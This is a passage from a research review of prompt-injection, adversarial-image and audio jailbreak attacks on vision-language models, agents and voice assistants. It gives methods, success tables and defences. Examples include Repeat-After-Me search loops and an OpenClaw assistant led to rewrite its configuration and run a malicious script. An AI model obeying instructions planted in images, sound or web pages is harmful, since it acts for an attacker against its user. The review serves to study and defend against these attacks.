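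Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October and published it on 21 October. Its timeline lists no fix. Brave makes a competing browser, so it has an interest in the result, and it gives no success rate, but its demonstration is specific enough for Perplexity to check. Prompt injection in AI browsers extends well beyond images. Trail of Bits separately found four prompt injection techniques that could steal private Gmail data through Comet, but does not describe them as image attacks. *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reports that the browser's assistant obeyed instructions in hidden page code. Opera first dismissed that report by mistake, then issued a fix that Brave tested and found effective.

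### Repeat-After-Me and current models

The most detailed tests on current models are in *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Meta. They argue that earlier tests were easier than a real attack, because in some the user asked for nothing in particular and in others any change to the answer counted as success. They therefore gave each model a scanned document and a specific question about it, and let the attacker change only the image.

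The attacker had two goals, each tested on 100 cases. The first was to extract a private detail about an invented user from the system prompt, which told the model not to reveal such details. The second was to make the model call a particular software tool, such as one that pays a bill. A call counted only if the model used the right tool with exactly the right inputs, in the format needed for the call to run. Describing the action or promising to do it did not count.

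Repeat-After-Me asks the model to begin its answer with particular words, after which the model can still answer the user's question. An ordinary planted instruction tells it to do something else instead. To trigger a tool call, the attack has the model begin with the call itself. To extract private details, it has the model begin a sentence that the model would naturally complete by revealing them. Carlini and colleagues' 2023 image attacks relied on the same tendency to continue from a given opening.

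The full attack also searches for better wording. Claude Opus 4.6 writes 32 versions of the sentence, and a program prints each one at the top of the document and sends it to the target model. Claude then scores the answers, and the best version becomes the starting point for the next round, for up to 50 rounds. A list of wordings that worked in earlier attacks provides further ideas. These are the success rates, in per cent:

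| Model | Tool call: ordinary instruction | Tool call: new wording, no search | Tool call: full attack | Private details: full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 4 | 47 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 | 47 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 32 | 85 | 99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24 | 78 | 96 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 41 | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1 | 29 | 85 | 82 |

On the three open models at the bottom, the new wording alone accounts for much of the effect, but on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, almost all of it comes from the search. The median successful attack took 17 rounds (about 540 queries) on Claude and 12 rounds (about 380 queries) on GPT-5.5. Attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro usually succeeded in the first round.

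The column for ordinary instructions is also a retest of earlier work, because Chen and colleagues based those instructions on examples from VPI-Bench, a collection of written attacks on agents that operate computers. None of the instructions extracted private details from the three commercial models. Among the attacks with optimised pixels, CoTTA, by Ding's group, reached at most 10% on tool calls, and two others never succeeded. Chen and colleagues had an interest in their own method comparing well, but the pixel attacks may also have failed for a simpler reason. A perturbation that makes a model mention a sentence may not be precise enough to make it write out a working command.

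#### What the attacker has to know

The search requires the attacker to test pictures on the target model with the user's question, or something close to it. Chen and colleagues also tested the attack without that advantage. When they printed the wording found for one document on another and used a different question, tool calls succeeded 30% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they searched on Claude Opus 4.7 and tried the results on other models, the rates were 20% on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. So text transfers between these models far better than jailbreak pictures did in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, but it loses a third to more than half of its effect.

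#### How visible the text has to be

The planted sentence normally stands on a black strip across the top of the page, where anyone who opened the document would see it. Chen and colleagues faded the strip until it almost matched the page and measured tool calls again. The number in each row gives the fading level, with higher numbers closer to the colour of the page, and success rates are in per cent:

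| Strip behind the text | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| 128 | 26 | 30 | 82 |
| 178 | 0 | 13 | 82 |
| 238 | 0 | 0 | 77 |

Small lettering had a similar effect. At a height of 8 pixels, the attack succeeded 7% of the time on Claude and 5% on GPT-5.5, but 76% on Gemini. Claude was also the family on which faint text lost most of its effect in the cancer study. GPT-4o, by contrast, had followed faint and clear text about equally, although that test required a much simpler result than a tool call. An attacker who needs to hide the text from people is therefore much more likely to succeed on some models than on others. Hiding the text may not matter in an automated process where nobody opens the documents.

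#### Defences

Chen and colleagues tried seven defences against the pictures that they had already made. These are six of them, with the tool-call success rates that remained, in per cent:

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Telling the model to treat text in images as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Telling it to use tools only when the user asks | 46 | 8 | 18 |
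| Heavy JPEG compression | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Halving the resolution and restoring it | 4 | 25 | 57 |
| Adding a transcript without suspected injections, and a warning | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| Adding a full transcript marked as untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |

A sentence in the system prompt greatly reduced the attack's success rate on Claude and Gemini but hardly affected it on GPT-5.5. Blurring, by contrast, worked best on GPT-5.5. An attacker who knew about the defence would probably succeed more often, because they could include it in the search, but the researchers did not test this.

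#### The OpenClaw test

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's devices. Chen and colleagues considered an owner who connects it to a public channel on the chat service Discord, where strangers can send it messages and pictures. OpenClaw surrounds such messages with warnings to the model not to follow instructions in them.

They first built a simulation of this set-up with 100 tasks. In each task, the attacker wanted the assistant to add a sentence to one of its configuration files without mentioning it in the channel. OpenClaw reads these files into its system prompt at every start, so the sentence would later carry the same authority as the owner's standing instructions. Even after a long search for better wording, text messages alone never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simpler text message combined with an optimised picture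 succeeded in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The researchers then sent one picture and one text message to a real OpenClaw assistant running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The assistant changed its configuration file, and after a follow-up request it downloaded and ran a malicious script. This confirms that the attack can work outside the simulation, but a single run gives no success rate. The text message helped make the model treat what followed as coming from the owner, so the attack was not purely visual. The paper mentions no fix by OpenClaw's developers or the companies whose models it tested.

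### Signs read by robots and vehicles

A robot or vehicle that uses a vision-language model to plan its movements may read any text in front of its camera, so anyone who can put up a sign can give it text without access to its files or network. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University reported such an attack, called CHAI. They searched for effective wordings, put them on signs and tested them on models that controlled emergency drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle.

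The sign must be legible from a distance and at an angle, so people nearby can read it too. It may still attract little attention, because streets are full of signs and the wording need not look like a threat. A more important limitation is that CHAI's targets were research systems, and a commercial vehicle may use separate software for steering and braking that never processes language. The experiments show a risk for machines that let a language model choose their actions, but they do not demonstrate a way to redirect cars on the road.

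### Reproduction and access

Attacks that use readable text have the widest conceptual replication of any considered so far. Separate groups, using different methods, have made commercial models from at least three companies act on words planted in medical images, shrunken photographs, browser screenshots and scanned documents. Several of these groups tested products open to the public, whereas attacks with optimised pictures have mostly been limited to experiments through an API.

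The individual attacks have been checked less than M-Attack, which has three independent reruns. The evidence for the scaled pictures, the Comet screenshots and Repeat-After-Me comes from the groups that first reported them. Shiroshima and Takemoto come closest to repeating an earlier study, but their figures are combined, so they can't be compared directly with those for the pictures in the cancer tests. Ordinary written instructions mostly failed when retested on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is therefore well established that models sometimes obey words in pictures, but much less certain that any particular published wording still works.

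An attacker can put a sentence on a web page for free, which is more realistic than obtaining a company's model weights. But on the most resistant models, a sentence written without searching for effective wording rarely produced a harmful action. That search can take hundreds of test queries, which cost money and may alert the developer. An attacker who can post a picture can often post plain text too, and the text may work just as well. The OpenClaw simulation is the best evidence that using a picture can make an attack more effective, since the same assistant resisted text alone.

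The main Repeat-After-Me tests put the malicious document in the user's own message, as when someone uploads a file they have received. A web-browsing agent usually receives images from a tool, and developers train models to give tool output less authority. Chen and colleagues expect their attack to be weaker when the image comes from a tool, but they did not test this. The 47% success rate on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 therefore applies to uploaded files and may overstate the danger from images an agent finds while browsing.

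## Perturbed images tested in live products and agents

Written instructions in a picture can make a product misbehave, but people who look closely can read them, whereas perturbations are much harder to notice. In most tests of perturbed pictures, a model only has to describe a photograph, so the results show that it makes mistakes but not whom they would harm. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested what such mistakes could do in six widely used models, in the Grok assistant on X, and in ChatGPT Atlas, an OpenAI web browser with a built-in assistant.

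Zhang and colleagues used a basic method, proposed in 2016, that computes one attack on several public models at once. They reasoned that if basic techniques work, a skilled attacker could do at least as well.

### Why an honest answer can do harm

People who ask Grok on X whether a photograph is genuine assume that it is assessing the photograph they see. If a perturbation makes Grok respond to something else, even an honest answer can mislead them. Readers then get the attacker's false claim from a source they trust. Zhang and colleagues call this "AI authority laundering".

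People tend to believe what a model asserts, and platforms tend to assume a picture is acceptable if a model will process it. An attacker can exploit both kinds of trust, which depend on the model usually behaving well. Few people would rely on a model known for lying, so training a model to be more honest could make a successful attack more valuable.

Zhang and colleagues work out which falsehoods are possible by imagining an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives. In the headline example given earlier, even this attacker could not have got Grok to name Musk when asked who had died, because no picture makes that an honest answer. Real perturbations give less control, so they can't achieve it either. People who see the picture and the answer must also notice nothing wrong.

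The experiments measured models' answers but not their effect on people's beliefs. Someone who wants to spread a falsehood can also write it themselves or forge a screenshot of a chatbot's reply. The main advantage of a perturbed image is that the reply is real, so it appears under the assistant's own account, and a sceptical reader who repeats the question may get the same answer. It is unclear how many more people this would persuade.

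### Eight photographs and forty answers

The eight historical photographs mentioned earlier included the moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Zhang and colleagues perturbed each one within 8/255 so that its encoding moved towards that of the words "fake news". With five answers per photograph, these were the results:

| Model | Answers calling the event fake | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
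| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27 of 40 | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 39 of 40 | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 40 of 40 | 100% |

Forty answers about eight photographs carry less information than forty answers about forty photographs. If a picture misleads a model once, it will probably do so again, so the later answers partly repeat the first. Statisticians estimate the number of independent answers that such a sample is worth as

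$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{40}{1 + 4r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between answers about the same photograph. If the answers were unrelated, $r$ would be 0 and the sample would be worth all 40. If each photograph always got the same answer, $r$ would be 1 and the sample would be worth eight.

Whether the sample counts as 40 independent answers or eight matters most for the middling results. Claude's error rate of 37.5% is compatible with an underlying rate of 23% to 54% (95% interval) if there are 40, and 9% to 76% if there are eight. Claude's 15 wrong answers were spread over at least seven photographs, so the correlation between its answers about the same photograph was probably no higher than about 0.5, which would make its sample worth at least 13 independent answers. Gemini's error rate of 100% is compatible with any underlying rate above 91% with 40 independent answers, and above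 63% with eight. The study can therefore distinguish Gemini and Grok from Claude, but not Claude from Qwen.

A larger problem is that the results table gives no comparison rate for the original photographs or for photographs with equally strong noise aimed at an unrelated target. When asked about the moon landing, ChatGPT replied that the picture looked altered or synthetic, which was true of the file it had received. In another test from the study, models identified the perturbed version of a portrait by its visible noise. Some of the "fake" verdicts may therefore be reactions to the noise rather than to the words "fake news". Either way, a reader who took the reply to mean that the landing never happened would be misled.

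### Faces, medicines and watches

For the celebrity identity swaps, Zhang and colleagues perturbed each of the ten photographs towards the nine others, which makes 90 pictures. The table shows how often, in per cent, four models failed to name the true person and how often they named the intended one:

| Model | True person hidden | Intended person named |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6 | 54.4 |
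| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8 | 48.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4 | 22.2 |

These 90 pictures also overlap, since they all come from ten originals. The budget was again 8/255. At 4/255, almost none of the pictures made a model output the intended name. Swaps between people of the same gender worked better than swaps across genders, but with only four women and six men, differences in pose or lighting could explain the pattern.

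GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing from the table because they declined to identify people, as they had with the earlier perturbed news article about a drug arrest. A second article shows that their encoders could also be misled. It reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and named him in the text, and Zhang and colleagues perturbed the whole screenshot towards a picture of Elon Musk. This time neither model refused, and both named Musk in every attempt. Only Llama 4 Maverick named Ahn. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two models refused the first time because the article linked a person to a crime. If so, the refusals depend on the story and don't prevent the encoders from misreading faces.

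The most dangerous result involved Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a photograph of its package to match a prenatal supplement, then asked six models whether it was safe to take during pregnancy. Five answered yes in all five tries, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and warned against it. The test used a single photograph and a perturbation budget four times the usual one. On X, the Grok assistant described a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, as safe to eat when given a perturbed picture of it. The study reports only individual exchanges with Grok on X and gives no success rates.

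The fake Rolex described earlier misled all six models, not only ChatGPT. The attack also worked as sabotage. All six models at first chose an Apple Watch over a cheaper Samsung. After Zhang and colleagues perturbed the image of the Apple Watch towards a toy watch made of candy, most of the models reversed their choice (all of them, according to a caption in the same paper). A budget of 4/255 was enough, although it had failed with faces. Sabotage is easier because the watch only has to look less desirable, not pass for a particular product.

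To test ChatGPT Atlas, the researchers took a screenshot of Amazon's search results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with an image of a candy watch perturbed to match an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended that product and called it "more premium" than the others. The study reports only this one exchange, and it used an edited screenshot rather than a live Amazon page. In a real listing, the perturbation would also have to survive Amazon's processing of the seller's picture.

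Search engines made similar errors. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for a perturbed photograph of Donald Trump. An assistant that checks a suspicious picture by searching for it could therefore find support for its mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also perturbed pictures that break platforms' content rules. Two commercial filters that had flagged the originals passed the perturbed versions, and three image generators accepted between 70% and 100% of requests that they had refused for the originals. In two further tests, perturbed pictures got past rules that protect some people's pictures but not others' 81% and 86% of the time. Each test used 100 pictures made from ten originals. Most of the generated images still showed the original subject. The researchers infer that the approval step relies on the picture's encoding, while the drawing step uses the picture's visible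 content.

### Where these attacks fail

Zhang and colleagues chose all their source and target pictures by hand, and say that attacks sometimes require choosing the picture and question carefully. They also report several ways an attack can fail or be noticed.

Prominent text is the main obstacle to the attack. When only the photographs in the two news articles were perturbed, the attack failed on every model. Perturbing the text as well made it work, but it failed again if the user asked what the article said about the person. The model then read the headline, found the full article online and gave the right name.

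A long answer can expose the error. Grok recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes for their "Air Jordan styling". Asked an open question about a perturbed image of a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, it warned of severe harm to the baby and then explained the dangers of Roaccutane, which would puzzle anyone holding the Tylenol. When the question asked for a single sentence, Grok gave only the false warning. An attacker can therefore hide the clue only by controlling the question. Zhang and colleagues suggest that products could help users by having models state what they perceive.

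Attentive users may also notice the perturbation, although the researchers made no special effort to hide it and an attacker could choose pairs of pictures that blend better. They also point out that an attack on a public platform can succeed even if only some people fail to notice the perturbation.

The researchers reported the findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, through its public channel for security reports on 3 February 2026. They offered to wait two months before publishing, and the paper says they received no response. It doesn't say whether xAI changed anything, and someone would need to test the perturbed images again to find out.

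### Agents built on a model the attacker can download

An agent takes a screenshot, decides what to do next and then clicks, types or runs a command, so a misread image can lead directly to an action. But agents are harder to attack than chatbots, because the attacker usually controls only one small image on a crowded screen, doesn't know what will appear around it, and needs the model to produce a command in exactly the format the agent's software accepts.

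*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) met these conditions with what it calls malicious image patches. The researchers attacked an agent that operates a Windows computer. A screen parser first marks the buttons and icons on the screenshot with numbered boxes. An open-weight model, Llama 3.2 Vision, then reads the marked screenshot and writes a short program, which the agent runs. The researchers perturbed a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a post on the social network Bluesky. The patch had to make the model write one of two complete programs, 33 and 52 tokens long, which would exhaust the computer's memory or open a website the user had not asked for. An attempt counted as a success only if the output matched the intended program exactly.

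They computed some patches for one request on one screen, and others for every combination of 12 requests and 12 screens. The ranges below cover both programs and both locations, in per cent. Models can always choose the likeliest next token or pick among likely ones at random, and the two columns show these settings:

| Patch computed on | Tested on | Likeliest token | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
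| One request, one screen | The same | 100 | 100 |
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100 | 31–66 |
| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0 | 0 |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and screens | 100 | 75–90 |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and screens, different parser | 40–98 | 24–71 |

A patch computed on varied examples thus works in situations the attacker never tried, while one computed on a single screen fails when the icons move. Success fell again when the agent had to open a browser and find the post by itself. The two programs then appeared in 67% and 42% of tests on new screens, with the model set to always pick the most likely token.

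All of these attacks required the model's weights. Aichberger and colleagues also computed one patch on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision, and it worked at least 90% of the time on each. It failed on a fourth version, even though Meta had trained one of the other three from it. Schaeffer's and Rando's groups found similar failures with jailbreak images.

Aichberger and colleagues argue that the threat is serious anyway, because with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. That calculation applies to agents running a model the attacker used to compute the patch. For other agents, the rate might be far below one in a million, and the experiments provide no basis for estimating it. The researchers also describe how a hijacked agent could repost the picture, spreading the attack to other agents, but they left that for later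 work.

An attack on a shopping agent can be subtler, because the harmful action is an ordinary purchase. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, built a mock web shop and perturbed one product's picture within 8/255. The seller doesn't know where on the page the picture will appear, so there is no fixed click to aim for. They worked instead on the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. Their attack raises

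$$\log \frac{A(\text{product})}{A(\text{screen})}$$

averaged over many page layouts, where $A$ is the total attention the model gives to a region while it writes its answer. Across four open-weight models, agents chose the perturbed product 83.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the same products unperturbed. With five products on the page, about 20% is what chance would give.

Companies often adapt open models before selling an agent, so Seip and Hein tested their images on four models that others had adapted. The attack worked almost as well on three of them as on the originals. On the fourth, which Nvidia adapted for reasoning about the physical world, the success rate fell from 94.4% to 57.8% with one type of prompt and from 80.8% to 35.0% with another. Further training had also weakened Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images, but Seip and Hein's attack usually kept most of its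 effect. A company that sells a lightly adapted public model should therefore assume that attackers can test against a model very close to its product.

*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the intended click. The researchers used the model's weights and the agent's code. The code matters because an agent's software discards most of what the model writes and acts on a few tokens, such as the number of the item to click, which changes whenever the page layout changes. The researchers therefore computed their perturbations on many layouts and targeted only the tokens that the software uses. The attacks succeeded in 85.4% to 96.2% of tests, depending on the agent, on layouts that had been used to compute the perturbations.

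Some of these agents worked on 13 public websites, but the researchers swapped the picture inside their own browser, so the sites never received a perturbed file. Most of the models were from 2023 and 2024. The experiment shows how well an attacker with full knowledge can steer an agent on realistic pages, but it did not test whether a shop's upload process would damage the picture first.

### Agents built on closed models

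An agent built on a closed model may still contain an open part. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, studied web agents that used GPT-4V or GPT-4o to make decisions. Some of these agents first ran a small open-weight model, called a captioner, to describe each picture in words. The researchers wrote 200 tasks on simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum sites, with a goal for the attacker in each, such as getting the agent to put a particular item in the basket. The attacker could perturb one picture by at most 16/256, and it filled less than 5% of the page:

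| What the attacker computed on | Agent | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| The captioner's own weights | GPT-4V with captioner | 67% |
| The captioner's own weights | GPT-4o with captioner | 31% |
| Public CLIP encoders | GPT-4o writing its own captions | 19% |
| Public CLIP encoders | GPT-4o without captions | 10% |

When the attacker had the captioner's weights, 92% of the captions carried the attacker's message, and GPT-4o acted on roughly a third of them. It read a false caption much as it would read planted text, which on its own reached the attacker's goal 40% of the time. The attacks in the two lower rows are the relevant ones for a closed product because they need neither the agent's weights nor a known component. Wu and colleagues started the agent on the page with the picture, so all four rates apply only once an agent has reached that page.

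In a simplified test, they also found that the CLIP attack succeeded 55% of the time when the picture was relatively large and no other text described it, but 13% of the time when the picture was small and had a description beside it. Shops nearly always print a product's name next to its picture. The finding is consistent with the trouble Zhang and colleagues had with headlines and packaging.

Adding a second model to check the agent's work helped only when the checker received clean input. With clean input, the checker lowered the captioner attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 31% to 25%. When the attack also reached the checker, the success rate rose to 36%, because the checker approved more of the actions the attacker wanted and sometimes recommended them.

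Two later groups retested these attacks and got weaker results. The CLIP attack had no effect in Seip and Hein's shop, where agents chose the perturbed product 19.7% of the time, slightly less often than without the attack. However, the budget was half the original, and the agents ran on small open models instead of GPT-4o. Han and colleagues adapted the captioner attack and counted only clicks that the browser carried out. Their version succeeded in 8.9% and 9.3% of tests on a simulated shop like Wu's, where the agent used the older open model CogVLM, and in about 15% on the public websites. Neither test exactly repeated the original, and both groups were presenting their own attacks. Still, the results suggest that the 67% success rate from 2024 depended heavily on GPT-4V's tendency to follow captions.

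Attacks computed on open agents have not worked on closed ones either. Seip and Hein optimised a single picture on three open models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, it did about as well as an unperturbed picture. Readable text transfers between models much better. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), selected pop-up pages written to mislead one open model also misled two others in 84% to 95% of tests.

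The ChatGPT Atlas demonstration, in which a perturbed thumbnail swayed a closed agent, seems to contradict this, but the two attacks work differently. Seip and Hein's picture draws a model's attention to a product without changing what the product appears to be, and how a model distributes its attention may be specific to that model. Zhang and colleagues made candy register as an Apple Watch, and the evidence on misperception attacks suggests that many encoders share such errors. The older CLIP attack also targeted an encoding, but it used the encoding of a written description, and such attacks tend to transfer less well than those that use a target picture. One exchange with Atlas can't establish how often the attack would fool a shopping agent. Measuring that would require testing many products, on pages that print the true name beside each picture, and counting what the agent puts in the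 basket.

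## Attacks through sound

Researchers have studied audio attacks much less than image attacks, even though a sound can reach every microphone in a room, while a perturbed thumbnail affects only agents that open the page it is on. The term "audio jailbreak" covers everything from noise computed using a model's weights to a persuasive request read aloud.

### Two designs of voice system

A cascaded voice system starts with a speech recogniser, which turns the recording into text. A language model answers the text, and a speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud. An end-to-end system has no transcript in the middle. An audio encoder converts the sound into vectors or tokens, and the language model processes them directly, much as a vision-language model processes a picture. In the notation used earlier, with $s$ for the recording, $R$ for the recogniser and $T$ for any accompanying text,

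$$\text{cascaded: } Y = g\big(R(s),\, T\big) \qquad\qquad \text{end-to-end: } Y = g\big(f(E(s),\, T)\big)$$

In the cascaded design, the language model receives only the speech recogniser's transcript. An attacker can say something persuasive or make the recogniser produce the wrong words, but a hiss that leaves the transcript unchanged can't affect the answer. In the end-to-end design, anything the encoder registers can affect the answer, including tone, accent and background noise. An attacker can therefore search for a noise that contains no words but still changes the answer.

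The end-to-end design makes some other attacks harder. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, used a speech synthesiser to read five kinds of text jailbreak aloud. These succeeded only 9.1% of the time on average on end-to-end models, compared with 42.7% for typed jailbreaks on text models. One reason is that many text jailbreaks are long, while some audio encoders accept no more than 30 seconds of sound. Another is that GCG, the text attack described earlier, produces strings containing punctuation and non-words that a synthesiser can't pronounce.

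A model's vulnerability to spoken requests depends on its training as well as its design. *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of audio jailbreaks, compared typed and spoken versions of the same harmful requests. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 9.6% of the typed requests and 58.9% of the spoken ones. For Qwen2-Audio, which uses a similar kind of encoder, the rates were 6.9% and 7.3%. LLaMA-Omni's safety training evidently did not carry over to speech.

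Outsiders may not know which design a commercial product uses. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *'From Prompt to Perturbation'* that OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4o's audio interface works, and they built their attack to work on either design.

### Early attacks on speech recognisers

The first computed audio attacks targeted systems that only transcribe speech. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner used a speech recogniser's weights to alter recordings so that it would transcribe them as phrases they chose. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a recording of someone asking about the weather was transcribed as a malicious command. The altered recordings no longer worked when Carlini and Wagner played them through a loudspeaker.

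CommanderSong, published the same year, hid commands in songs and reported that some still worked after playback. Over-the-air tests, in which a loudspeaker plays the attack and a microphone picks it up, are harder than file uploads because the equipment distorts the sound, walls add echoes and other noises mix in. Later researchers accounted for this by simulating the distortion while computing the perturbation.

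An audio attack that produces a false transcript could still work on a cascaded voice system, which passes the transcript to a language model. It should have little effect on an end-to-end system, which has no transcript. To attack end-to-end systems, attackers have to compute a new kind of perturbation that changes the model's answer.

### Noise computed on open models

A digital recording is a list of numbers between −1 and 1. The models discussed here typically use 16,000 numbers per second, so a four-second clip gives an attacker 64,000 to adjust. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the change to each number, as it does for pixels. The budget is only a rough guide to what people will notice, because a faint hiss is more obvious in a quiet room than under music.

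In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) used full access to Qwen2-Audio to compute two- and four-second noises that made it write "Hey Qwen", either alone, with an order to delete calendar events, or with an order to send money. Each noise took 5,000 optimisation steps. When they fed the file directly to the model, all ten answers matched the target in every setting, even at a noise budget of 0.01.

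For the over-the-air test, a laptop played a noise with a budget of 0.1 and an iPhone recorded it. A noise computed without simulated distortion never worked. When the researchers randomly shifted the noise in time and removed random frequency bands during the computation, the success rate rose to 70%. Adding background noise as well raised it to 100%, or ten answers out of ten, which is too few to show how well the attack would work in other rooms or on other devices.

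The model wrote an order to delete calendar events but could not delete any, because it had no calendar connected to it. It also had no bank account or wake-word detector connected, and Sadasivan and colleagues call this a basic test scenario. Changing the recorded noise's sample rate by 20% reduced the success rate to zero, as did compressing the noise with EnCodec, a neural network that encodes and rebuilds sound. However, an attacker who expected these defences could simulate them while computing the noise.

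#### AudioJailbreak

The attack by Chen, Song and colleagues has two versions. In one, the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the model should refuse. In the other, the attacker waits until someone has asked a voice assistant a question, then plays a sound straight afterwards. This attacker doesn't know what the user will ask or how the room will distort the sound, so the computation covers many questions and many rooms:

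$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{i}\sum_{j} -\log p\big(y \mid u_i \,\Vert\, (x+\delta) * r_j\big)$$

Here $u_i$ is a recorded question, $\Vert$ means "followed by", $x$ is the attacker's original sound and $\delta$ is the perturbation. The room response $r_j$ lists the strength and delay of the echoes in room $j$, and the operation $*$ adds those echoes to the sound. The target answer $y$ was a fixed refusal containing a swear word. A successful attack therefore made the assistant rudely refuse to answer an ordinary question, which is a nuisance to the user but doesn't involve harmful instructions.

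The researchers tested eight open models, with the user's question and the attack coming from loudspeakers on opposite sides of a phone. The table gives the range of success rates across the models, in per cent:

| Distance | Single try | At least one success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66–84 | 94–100 |
| 2 metres | 40–68 | 40–92 |
| 3 metres | 22–44 | 30–70 |

The paper's claim of 30% to 70% success at three metres counts an attack as successful if at least one of ten tries works. The weakest result, on Qwen-Audio, was 30% by that measure and 22% for a single try. If the tries had been independent, a 22% chance per try would have produced at least one success in ten about 92% of the time. The sound seems to have worked reliably with some questions and almost never with others, so replaying it would help an attacker little.

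Six of the eight models also have exactly the same gaps between their single-try rates at all three distances, which would be unusual for separate measurements. The general finding is better supported than the exact rates because Sadasivan and colleagues, working independently, also controlled an open model's output over the air. Both teams' attacks failed completely without simulated distortion. Chen, Song and colleagues also reran the sound attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues published in 2023. It was about as effective as their own attack when uploaded as a file, but it never worked through a loudspeaker.

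The attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio had to rely on transfer from open surrogate models. Every attempt to get harmful answers failed. The attacks produced the swearing refusal at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of questions, depending on the surrogate model.

Ordinary speech may explain part of this modest transfer. The original sound $x$ used on GPT-4o-Audio and over the air was a voice telling the model to ignore its previous instruction and give the rude reply. Chen, Song and colleagues acknowledge that some of their original sounds worked on a model without any perturbation. Versions built on music or birdsong avoid this ambiguity, and they succeeded almost every time on the open models when uploaded as files. In a listening test with 30 people, about 90% of responses to sounds of this type reported no instruction. The researchers did not report results for these versions on GPT-4o-Audio.

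#### WhisperInject

Dingeto and colleagues tested their attack, WhisperInject, on newer open models, namely two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, two of Gemma 3n, and Phi-4-Multimodal. The attack perturbs a recording of "How's the weather today?" so that the model responds with harmful content.

The attack works in two stages. In the first, a program computes a perturbation that gets the model to answer a harmful request in its own words. At each of up to 100 steps, the program collects six candidate answers, and another model scores how harmful they are. In the second stage, the program perturbs the weather question until the model gives the answer found in the first. The researchers reasoned that a model would produce its own phrasing more readily than a sentence written by someone else. Both stages need the model's weights, and together they took 10 to 15 minutes per request on a high-end graphics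 processor.

The success rate depended on how answers were judged and which requests were used. On 100 requests from JailbreakBench, it averaged 46.4% under a rule that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, and 74.8% under Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. On 23 requests from AdvBench, the rates were 70.5% and 80.9%. The paper's headline range of 60% to 78% appears to come from weighting the two sets equally, although the JailbreakBench set is more than four times as large.

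This is strong evidence that computed noise can control an open model, because nobody would expect a weather question by itself to produce harmful advice. The noise was large, though, with a budget of 0.2, which is 20 times the smallest that Sadasivan and colleagues used. All six listeners confirmed that the recording sounded like the weather question, so the words were intelligible, but the listeners were not asked whether anything sounded wrong.

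Dingeto and colleagues describe a scenario in which a viral video hijacks millions of devices. They did not test whether their attack works when played through the air or transfers to closed models, and it would have to do both for that scenario to happen.

### Persuasion without a perturbation

An attacker can also try to persuade a voice model to break its rules. *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used short spoken stories with a setting, a character and a plot. The attacker only needs to be able to speak to the system. Huang and colleagues give the attack's average success rate on GPT-4o as 77.8% across six kinds of forbidden request, with the speech played through the air. They classify the target as a cascaded system. If that is right, the test mostly showed that a story, typed or spoken, could persuade GPT-4o's text model.

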